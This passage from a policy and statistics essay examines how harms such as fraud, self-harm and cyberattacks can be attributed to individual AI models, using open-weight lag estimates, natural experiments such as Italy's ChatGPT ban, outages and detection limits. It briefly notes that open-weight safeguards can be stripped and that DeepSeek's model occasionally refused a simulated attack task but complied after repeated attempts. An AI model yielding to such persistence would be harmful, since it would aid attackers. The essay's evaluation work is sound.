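Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. The worker would still have fallen ill if any one of the mines had not exposed him or her. All five mines could therefore escape liability under the ordinary "but-for" test, which holds a defendant liable only if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Some jurisdictions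 drop the test in such cases and hold each mine liable.

### How long a model's lead lasts

Substitution also limits how long a model can have an effect of its own. If a new model is the first that can do something very useful to criminals, its effect shrinks once a substitute appears, because the comparison is with a world that lacks the model but still has its rivals. Open-weight models are the most important substitutes for misuse, because people can remove their safeguards and developers can't take back the copies.

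*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026.

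In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

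These lags are short compared with the reporting period of most outcome statistics. Suppose a new model raises a country's monthly fraud losses by 8%, and after three months everybody can get the same help elsewhere. Losses stay 8% higher after the substitutes arrive, so the first year's total is also 8% higher, assuming losses would otherwise have been steady. But only the excess from the first three months, equal to 2% of a normal year's losses, is this model's own effect. The later excess is an effect of AI in general. If a model raised cyberattack losses by the same 8% and kept its lead for six and a half months, its own effect would be about 4% of a normal year's losses.

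The lag is only a rough guide to how long the effect lasts. Criminals may stay with the old model after a new one matches its test score, because they may not have noticed the new one or be able to run it. Cost may not be much of an obstacle to switching. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude models of similar or greater skill. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but complied after a few more attempts. The effect could also be shorter than the lag, or never exist, if another proprietary model is equally capable and its safeguards are equally easy to defeat. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The lag doesn't limit how long the effect lasts when the harm comes from advice given to people who weren't looking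 for it.

A model may also bring harm forward without adding much to the eventual total. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. Lambert argued that if the model's weights had leaked, cyberattacks would have accelerated without a step change, and the world would have been "more or less fine" (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Lambert based this on GLM-5.3, a model he considered comparable, which had been available for over a month without much visible damage. After a run of critical software flaws became known in October, Lambert largely kept to this view but was nervous about it.

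A serious weakness of the comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had spent those months fixing flaws, some with the help of the best closed models. This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. We therefore can't infer from what happened after GLM-5.3's release what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April, when many of those flaws were still unfixed. GLM-5.3 also scores five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

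### Harm prevented

A world without the model would also lack whatever protection the model provides. The model's net effect on a harm is the harm it causes minus the harm it prevents, with both measured against the same baseline.

Substitution applies to protection as well. Suppose that banks use model A to stop 600 frauds a year, and that without A they would use B and stop 540 of them. A then causes 1,000 frauds and prevents 60, a net effect of 940. Generative AI as a whole causes 10,000 and prevents 600, a net effect of 9,400. An analyst who subtracted all 600 from A's 1,000 would be measuring A's harm against a world without A but its protection against a world without generative AI, and would understate A's net harm.

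An outcome statistic reflects only the net effect. Suppose 100,000 people talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it leads 30 of them to harm themselves but prevents 50 others from doing so. Hospital admissions fall by 20 even though the chatbot caused 30 injuries. The chatbot reduces self-harm compared with no chatbot, but it causes 30 more cases than a chatbot whose better safeguards would have avoided those injuries and still helped the 50. The first comparison would support a safety case's claim that the chatbot doesn't increase self-harm, while a family in court would rely on the second.

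Prevented harm is hard to count because it leaves few records. Hospitals don't record admissions that a conversation with the model prevented, and a company whose supplier fixed a flaw in time has no break-in to report. The same model can find a flaw for an attacker and for the engineer who fixes it, so counting only attacks would overstate its net harm. Lambert argues that open models help keep the balance between attackers and defenders, but a count of discovered flaws can't show whether this is true.

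Net harm is also different from net benefit. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes its reasoning about whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. A model could increase fraud and still be worth having for other reasons, but those reasons wouldn't be evidence about its effect on fraud.

### Estimating the baseline from data

The simplest way to build a baseline from outcome statistics is to extend the trend from before the release. The invented country introduced at the beginning recorded fraud losses of $1,000 million in the year before the release and $1,260 million in the year after. Suppose losses in the three years before those two were $700 million, $800 million and $900 million. If losses had kept rising by $100 million a year, they would have reached $1,100 million, so the apparent effect is $160 million. If they had kept growing at their average rate of about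 12.6% a year, they would have reached $1,126 million, so the apparent effect is $134 million.

The model's actual effect in that example was $30 million. Both estimates are more than four times too high because extrapolation attributes every departure from the trend to the model, including those caused by better reporting by banks and the use of other models. The choice of trend also matters more as time passes. After four years, the two forecasts would be $1,400 million and about $1,609 million. An analyst who wants a baseline without generative AI has to extrapolate over at least that long, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

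A synthetic control uses what happened elsewhere. Economists have used the method to study policies adopted in one place, such as California's tobacco-control programme. The analyst finds a weighted mixture of unaffected places whose past figures closely match those of the affected place, then uses the mixture to estimate what would have happened there. Suppose a developer releases a model only in country X, and these are annual fraud losses per adult:

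| | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country Y | $80 | $90 | $100 | $108 |
| Country Z | $140 | $150 | $160 | $174 |
| Two-thirds Y, one-third Z | $100 | $110 | $120 | $130 |
| Country X | $100 | $110 | $120 | $137 |

The mixture matches X exactly before the release and reaches $130 afterwards, so the estimated effect of the model is $7 per adult. Unlike extrapolation, this method accounts for changes that affect all three countries, such as a new kind of scam. To judge whether the $7 could be chance, the analyst repeats the calculation for countries that never got the model. If gaps that large are common among them, the $7 is weak evidence that the model had an effect.

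Synthetic control needs places that the model didn't reach, and a worldwide release leaves few of them. Developers exclude some countries, but people there can often get access through a reseller or by disguising their location, and anyone can download open weights. A fraudster in X can also use the model to rob pensioners in Y, which raises losses in Y even if nobody there has used it. If the model has half as much effect in Y and Z as in X, a synthetic control built from Y and Z will underestimate the effect in X by half.

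Untouched places may also be the wrong baseline. A country where people use rival models can help estimate the effect of releasing one more. A country with hardly any AI use is closer to a baseline without generative AI, but it probably also has fewer people online and different kinds of fraud, which makes it a poor match for X. Analysts could instead compare crimes within one country, such as online fraud and burglary. This avoids the problems of comparing countries, but burglars may switch to online fraud because AI has made it easier, and the fall in burglary would then exaggerate the estimated effect.

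In most cases, the only comparison left is between regions, age groups or professions that use a model more and those that use it less. If harm rises most where use rises most, that is some evidence of an effect. But people choose how much to use a model, and the heaviest users may already have been at greater risk, as in the example of the chatbot that attracted people in distress.

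## Natural experiments on a single AI system

When a chatbot fails for an afternoon or a regulator blocks it for a month, its users lose access. Economists call this a natural experiment because an event outside the researchers' control changes who is exposed, for reasons that have little to do with who was already at risk. If the event affects one system and not its competitors, a resulting change in harm is evidence about that system. The records of harm don't have to name the system, because the time and place of the event identify it.

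### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose country X blocks a chatbot for a month because it gives bad advice about medicines, while country Y leaves it available. Hospital admissions for poisoning in X go from 400 in the month before to 410 during the block. In Y they go from 300 to 340. Then:

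effect of the block = (410 − 400) − (340 − 300) = −30

The block prevented about 30 poisonings, even though admissions in X rose.

This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without the block, admissions in X would have risen by the same number as in Y. Nobody can test that directly, so analysts usually check that admissions in the two countries followed similar trends in earlier months, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

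Researchers also have to decide whether "parallel" trends means equal changes in numbers or in percentages. Admissions in Y rose by 13%. If those in X would also have risen by 13%, they would have reached 453, and the block prevented 43 poisonings instead of the 30 estimated by assuming an equal change in numbers. The choice matters less when the two groups start from similar levels.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

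On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, researchers have repeatedly used it as a natural experiment, but mostly to study productivity, financial markets and writing. For example, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used it to study how many reviews consumers post.

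Three papers used the public activity log of the code-sharing site GitHub to measure the ban's effect on programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) appeared while the ban was still in force. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger analysis that replaced the 2023 paper. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period.

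| | GitHub users | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | two workdays before and two after | about 50% fewer users released software |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | four workdays before and four after | no systematic effect on experienced users' overall output; less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active at first |
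| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | eight weeks before, four during and four after | productivity down 6.4% |

The evidence for the 50% figure is weak. On an average day, 2.4% of the programmers in the sample released software, and the ban was estimated to lower that by 1.2 percentage points among those who listed an employer or other organisation. But this was the only statistically significant result among the 16 main estimates, which covered four measures of output, two kinds of user and two periods. If the ban had no effect, about one of the 16 would still be expected to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

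The two later papers disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers did more and better work in the first days without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gain the most productivity from having it. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period for studying software, which people write in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That could explain the disagreement, though the papers also use different comparison countries and measures of output. Three analyses of the same ban in the same log produced a large fall, a small fall and a temporary rise. A regulator should expect at least as much disagreement over a harm, because records of harms are usually much worse.

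Another difficulty is that users can evade a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians' searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, rose after the ChatGPT ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. They suspected that programmers released less software because they were busy getting around the ban. If so, the estimate measured the disruption from evading the ban more than the value of ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues, however, ran their own checks and concluded that VPNs and switching to other models were unlikely to have changed their results much.

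An analyst who knows how many people evaded a ban can correct for the evasion. Suppose a ban reduced self-harm among a chatbot's users by 3%, but 40% of them kept using the chatbot through a VPN. If those 40% were unaffected and otherwise similar to the rest, the reduction among people who lost access was 3% ÷ 60% = 5%. The same correction would be unreliable for fraud, since fraudsters often disguise their location anyway and would probably evade a ban more often than most people.

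National bans are a poor way to study an AI system's effect on fraud, because the fraudsters may be abroad, where they can still use the system. Bans work better for studying harms that users suffer themselves, such as self-harm or poisoning.

The ban also covered a product, not the underlying technology. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. A study of the ban therefore can't show what Italy would have been like without OpenAI's models.

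Researchers in finance could make a tighter comparison. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares, which usually means investors are less sure what a share is worth. According to Mirova's summary of that paper, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban.

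Bertomeu and colleagues also used AI-text detection to check that the Italian analysts used less AI. The same check could help with attribution. Suppose that AI normally writes 400 of the phishing emails that spam filters catch each hour, and that this number falls to 300 while model A is down. If nothing else changed, A normally wrote at least 100 of the 400, and more if some fraudsters switched to another model during the outage. Investigators would learn this without A's logs or a detector that can distinguish between models' styles. However, fraudsters who write their emails days in advance would make this estimate less accurate.

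### Outages

Outages are shorter than bans but far more frequent. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used them in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* to study whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Their university, SMU in Singapore, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a different team's finding that small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped doing so during outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) comes closer to studying a harm, since it examines whether generative AI makes small investors herd together and so adds to market-wide risk.

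An outage resembles the baseline in which one model is missing and its rivals remain, but people who expect the model back within hours are less likely to open an account elsewhere. A short outage could therefore make a model look harder to replace than it is.

Users can also wait until an outage ends, so an outage may delay harm without preventing it. Suppose banks normally receive 100 fraud reports an hour, and receive 90 an hour during a four-hour outage. If the delayed fraud adds 40 reports the next day, the outage prevented nothing, even though an analyst who counted only those four hours would conclude that the model causes 10% of the fraud. The analyst has to keep counting until any rebound is over, and over that longer period 40 reports may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

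Comparing outages at several developers could show how readily people switch between AI systems. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) summarises a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If losing two models at once has a much larger effect than the two separate outages combined, people probably switch to one when the other is down. Simultaneous outages are harder to interpret, though, because a fault at a shared cloud provider could also take down banks or shops and directly change the amount of fraud.

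Studies of outages mostly can't detect harms that develop slowly. Someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot over six months won't recover during a two-hour outage, and might feel worse. Finding no effect during outages would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot does no lasting damage.

### Facebook's launch, college by college

A staged rollout, in which a company gives some places access before others, can last long enough to show slower effects. In late 2023, the petition site Change.org launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared the countries and found that the tool changed how petitions were written but not how well they did. Similarly, a model could make scam emails more polished without increasing the number of people who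 pay.

The best-known study of this kind, *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Makarin and Levy, 2022), concerns Facebook, which began at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two and a half years. The study combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the study compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet.

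Facebook's arrival on campus raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The estimate covers everyone on campus, including students who never joined but whose friends did. An experiment that pays scattered individuals to quit would miss that indirect effect.

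Braghieri and colleagues also estimated how much of the rise in severe depression among students Facebook would explain. Facebook's arrival raised the proportion of students who reported severe depression in the past year by 2.96 percentage points, while that proportion rose by about 12.15 points between 2000 and 2019. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 24%. Regulators would like to have such a figure for an AI model, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that students in 2019 used Facebook about as much as students did in 2005, that the site was still as harmful, and that the harm does not build up over time. The researchers advise caution, and their own finding that the effect grew with longer exposure casts doubt on the last assumption.

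Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, questions the 0.085 estimate in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook launched at elite universities first and at less selective colleges later, and for privacy reasons the original researchers could only place each college in one of four groups by semester of launch. Most of the clean comparison is between the first and last groups, so it compares students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as the estimated effect. Groups that differed that much at the start may well have been changing at different rates too.

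Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.02 to 0.14, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the original estimate of 0.085. Eckles doesn't claim that the two estimates really differ. The authors replied that dropping the first group could bias the estimate downwards, since its students had been exposed for longest and might have been more vulnerable. That is a fair point about the size of the average effect, but it doesn't answer Eckles's main worry, which is whether these groups would have followed parallel trends.

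In a second analysis, Braghieri and colleagues compare students at the same college in the same survey who had been able to use Facebook for different lengths of time. This avoids comparing Harvard with a community college, but it is only a partial answer because students in different years of a degree may differ in other ways. On balance, the study is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it did.

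Few developers will have a comparison as good as this one. Students needed an email address from their own college to join Facebook, which had very few close substitutes at the time. AI developers usually open a new model to most of the world within days, and anyone still waiting can use a competitor's.

### Withdrawn features, retired models and age limits

Companies also remove features, which can provide a natural experiment on a single product. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data. Replika responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. If it had done so only in Italy, researchers could have compared Italian users with users elsewhere.

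In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. This is only a before-and-after count, but for the tone of posts they also compared the change with that in the same weeks of 2022. The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points.

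The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study can't establish causation. Daily posts also quadrupled after the change, so the people posting in February may not have been the same people who posted in January. Most importantly, the study measures distress at losing a feature, which doesn't show whether using it had been good or bad for anyone, just as painful withdrawal from a drug doesn't show whether the drug was helping the patient.

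In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 active Replika users from their Reddit posts and tracked their writing for a year before and after their first post in a Replika forum. Matched comparison groups included people who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which helps to separate Replika's effect from that of chatbots in general. Replika users' language showed larger increases in signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

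The outcome is closer to a harm than anything in the Italian studies, but no outside event determined who started using Replika or when. A man whose marriage ends in March may download Replika in April and write gloomier posts all summer because of the divorce. Matching on his earlier posts can't correct for the divorce, because he wrote them before it happened. The date of a first forum post is also a poor guide to when someone started using the app. The study's data start in January 2023, so some long-standing users may have posted for the first time only because they were upset about the change that February.

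OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a model to which some users had become very attached, looks more promising. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, then brought the older model back after protests. It permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Most of the research so far describes the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines how users wrote about the loss in 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger set of posts by theme, and about 15% of them concern people's experiences with the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares the psychological safety of replies from successive GPT models, but doesn't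 measure what happened to their users.

Estimating GPT-4o's effect on self-harm from these events would be hard. The first change replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so it allowed only a comparison of the two models' safety, and the reversal cut that comparison short. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that, by the final shutdown, OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chatted with GPT-4o each day. Even if the model had doubled those users' risk, removing it would lower self-harm among all ChatGPT users by only about 0.1%. OpenAI also retired four other models on the same day, according to the blog post *The End of GPT-4o* (2026).

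Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters created by other users, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025. An analyst could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds, before and after that date. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the site's age checks as weak, because teenagers can sign up with a false age. Suppose 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds used the site and half of them lost access to these conversations. If losing access cut self-harm among those teenagers by a fifth, self-harm across the age group would fall by only 1%. Some of them would also have moved to another companion app.

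No published study appears to have used the end of GPT-4o or the limit at Character.AI to estimate harm to users. Nobody seems to have used any outage, ban or withdrawal to estimate one AI model's effect on deaths, hospital visits, fraud losses or cyberattacks.

### Which harms have usable dates

One reason for this gap is that GitHub records the time of every change to a project and stock exchanges record the time of every trade, so researchers can see what happened within hours of a ban or an outage. Kreitmeir and Raschky remark that such frequent and comparable data are hard to find even for office work. With harms, there is also a delay between the use of a model and the injury or loss. The table gives rough judgements about both the data and the delay.

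| Outcome | How precisely records date it | Delay after use of a model | Events it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to poison centres and crisis lines | minute | minutes to days | long outages, bans, new safeguards |
| Phishing emails and malicious files caught by filters | second | hours to weeks | outages, bans |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | hour or day | hours to months | bans, new safeguards |
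| Fraudulent bank transfers | second | days to months | bans, staged rollouts |
| Suicides | usually the day, but published much later | hours to years | lasting changes only |
| Data breaches | often only the date of discovery | weeks to months | lasting changes, if any |
| Biological incidents | varies | months or longer | none, because they are too rare |

A precise date for a harm isn't enough if the delay between the use of the AI system and the harm varies a great deal. A bank knows to the second when a victim sent $50,000 to a fake investment firm, but the fraudster may have spent four months winning the victim's trust. An outage of the AI system on the day of the transfer would make no difference to that loss. Annual national totals are too coarse to show the effect of most outages and similar events, even when the individual records behind them are precise.

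### Randomising the timing of safeguards

Instead of waiting for an outage, a developer that is about to introduce a safeguard everywhere could randomise the order in which places receive it. This would be easier to justify than some other experiments. Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to use an AI companion would be impractical and unethical, and few people would want a company to give half its users a more dangerous chatbot.

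Suppose a developer has a new safeguard for conversations about suicide and needs two months to introduce it across 40 regions. It draws lots, and 20 regions get the safeguard a month before the others. Each half had 5,100 emergency visits for self-harm in the month before. During the month in which only the early half has the safeguard, there are 5,000 visits in the early regions and 5,200 in the late ones:

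effect of the safeguard = (5,000 − 5,100) − (5,200 − 5,100) = −200

The safeguard appears to have prevented 200 visits, or about 4%. Because a lottery chose the regions, the two halves should otherwise differ only by chance. If visits vary only as random counts do, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the safeguard did nothing. Real visits also vary with the weather and school terms, so a developer would need more regions, a longer period or a larger effect to be confident that the safeguard worked.

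The estimated effect would be attributable to one developer, since rival models stayed the same throughout. The estimate would also show how much harm the same model would have caused with better protection, which matters in court. A developer could retire an old model in the same way, by moving regions to its replacement in a random order over several weeks.

Randomising by region has two advantages over randomising by account. Hospitals can count visits by region without learning who used the chatbot, whereas an experiment on accounts would have to link chat records to medical ones. A regional experiment also captures effects on people who don't use the chatbot. However, its estimates are less precise, because most people in each region never have the relevant conversations.

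The main ethical limit is that a developer shouldn't withhold a safeguard from anyone to get a better estimate if it has good evidence that the safeguard prevents suicides and can switch it on everywhere today. A lottery is easier to defend when the rollout has to be gradual, or when experts disagree about whether the safeguard will help. For instance, refusing to discuss suicide at all might drive some people away from the only place where they were willing to talk about it. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes a milder version of the problem, in which companies avoid blocking customers from a call centre just to measure its value and use natural experiments instead.

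Someone outside the company should approve the trial plan, monitor the results and be able to end the trial early. An abrupt change can cause a lot of distress, as it did among Replika's users, and children would need stronger protection than adults. Outsiders should also be able to check the analysis. A large experiment on quitting Facebook and Instagram had 27 authors, eight of whom worked for Meta, which owns both, according to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025). Publishing the method before the trial starts would make it harder for a developer to choose the most flattering result afterwards.

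Safeguards against criminals are harder to test with a staggered rollout. If a developer introduces a fraud filter in half the world first, fraudsters there can use a VPN to appear to be in the other half. The early regions would then look safer partly because their fraudsters seemed to be elsewhere. Announcing the schedule in advance would make this easier, because fraudsters would know which regions didn't have the filter yet.

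## What a flat or empty statistic can show

Without an experiment of that kind, a developer can still point to a statistic that hasn't risen and argue that its model must be safe, because a dangerous model would have increased deaths or attacks. The strength of this argument depends on the detection limit, the smallest change that an analyst can distinguish from ordinary variation in the statistic.

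### Suicides and the size of a visible change

About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give 48,824 deaths for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025. These totals would vary a little by chance even if nothing that affects suicide ever changed. When events happen independently, the standard deviation of a yearly count is about the square root of the count:

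- one year: √49,000 ≈ 221 deaths
- difference between two years: √(49,000 + 49,000) ≈ 313 deaths
- 95% range for that difference: ± 1.96 × 313 ≈ ± 610 deaths

Chance can therefore hide a change of roughly 600 deaths. A true rise of that size would be detectable only about half the time. The rise would have to be about 880 deaths to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The lawsuits against chatbot developers concern individual deaths. If courts confirmed that a chatbot had caused 100 deaths in a single year, that would be a terrible finding about the product, but those deaths would have raised the national total by only 0.2%, a sixth of the detection limit.

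Ordinary drift in the number of suicides can hide a larger effect of AI than chance alone can. CNN (2023) reported that the suicide rate rose by 10% in the two years to 2022. Almost all of that rise came before the release of ChatGPT, and 10% of today's total is about 4,900 deaths. In 2024 there were about 500 fewer suicides than in 2023, and experts told Newsday that it was hard to know exactly why. Suppose that causes unrelated to AI typically move the total up or down by 1,000 deaths a year. The standard deviation of the year-to-year difference is then √(313² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,048, and the detection limit rises from about 600 deaths to about 2,050.

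A trend can also look flat because the analyst happened to compare two years with similar rates. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) found no significant change in the suicide rate between 2018 (14.2 deaths per 100,000 people) and 2023 (14.1). Comparing only those two years would miss a two-year fall and the 10% rise that followed it.

Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single year. *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that firearm suicides reached their highest level in 2025 while suicides by other means continued to fall. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* suggests that the national crisis line, 988, may have contributed to the small declines since 2022. The line launched a few months before ChatGPT, so any lives it saved could have masked any deaths caused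 by chatbots.

As in the poisoning example, people who never used the chatbot dilute its effect on the national total. If the chatbot raised the risk by 10% for a group that would otherwise have had 4,900 suicides a year, it would add 490 deaths, too few to notice in that total. Comparing two years in which the chatbot was equally popular and equally harmful would not reveal its effect, because both totals would include the extra deaths.

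Looking only at young people, who may use chatbots more, is of limited help. If 6,000 of the deaths are among people aged 10 to 24, chance variation hides a change of about 215 deaths. But CDC's *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* cites a 62% rise in this group's suicide rate between 2007 and 2021, an average of 3.5% a year. At that pace, a group with 6,000 deaths would have about 210 more each year without any effect from chatbots. The rate has since fallen, so an analyst can't simply extend the old trend to estimate what would have happened without chatbots.

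### Waiting for death certificates

American officials typically publish final death statistics 11 months after the year ends, so a death in January enters a final national total almost two years later. By then the developer has often replaced the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT more than nine months before final figures could be expected for 2025, the model's last full year in use.

Provisional figures come out sooner than final ones, but they can change direction. Using records received by 10 May 2026, Ahmad and colleagues counted 35 fewer suicides in 2025 than in 2024. By September, KFF was reporting an increase of nearly 250. Some certificates arrive late because certain causes of death take longer to investigate. Both changes are well within the range of chance, but a developer could have cited the May figure as a fall, and a critic the September figure as a rise.

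Emergency department data can track suicidal behaviour in near real time, according to CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that suspected attempts made up a smaller share of all emergency visits in 2025 than in 2021, with the largest declines among adolescents and females. This is some evidence against chatbots having caused a huge wave of suicide attempts among teenagers. It is weak evidence against a small increase, because the share also depends on how many people come to hospital for other reasons, and because the suicide rate had jumped in 2021.

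### Biological attacks and the rule of three

With biological attacks the difficulty is different, because the number that anyone has attributed to an AI model's help is close to zero. Statisticians have a simple rule for an empty record. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so zero events in n years is compatible with any rate up to about 3/n:

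- one clean year: up to 3 attacks a year
- four clean years: up to 0.75 attacks a year
- 300 clean years: up to 0.01 attacks a year

If no attack had occurred in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that alone would not rule out a true rate of three attacks every four years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* imagines a safety case that has to show the yearly probability of a disaster is below one in ten million. To support that figure with a clean record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years without a disaster.

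The rule can also set the upper limit too low, because it assumes that the rate was constant and that somebody would have noticed every attack. Neither assumption is likely to hold here. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's tests in the previous year showed that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, whereas its current models are more capable. If only the past year's models could have helped an attacker, only one of the four years counts, and the upper limit is 3 attacks a year. If investigators would also recognise only half of all AI-assisted attacks, the limit doubles to 6. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calls the first of its six phases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warns against reading it as proof that no harm has happened.

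### Why one attack would not settle the matter

A single attack would end the clean record but leave the rate very uncertain. One event in five years is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 events a year, a range of more than 200-fold.

Investigators would also have to establish that an outbreak was an attack. In 1984, members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among the restaurants' staff, and it took about a year to discover that the contamination was deliberate. Governments may also conceal the cause of an outbreak. After anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

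After confirming an attack, investigators still have to find out which tools the attackers used. They sometimes learn that a suspect used a chatbot. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In such cases, police know whose devices to search. If nobody knows who released a pathogen, there are no devices to search, and the pathogen carries no trace of the software that helped someone grow it. Even with chat logs, investigators would have to work out whether the attackers could have done the same with textbooks or another model.

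Even a developer that examines its own logs may not be able to tell whether a user intended harm. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of harm it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a military institution doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Anthropic told a newspaper that it didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Blocked requests like these are useful as near misses, but they can't be converted into a number of attacks.

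### Trials with novices

Instead of outcome data, developers and researchers mainly use controlled trials. They give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The difference, called uplift, is a leading indicator, like the fraud tests described earlier.

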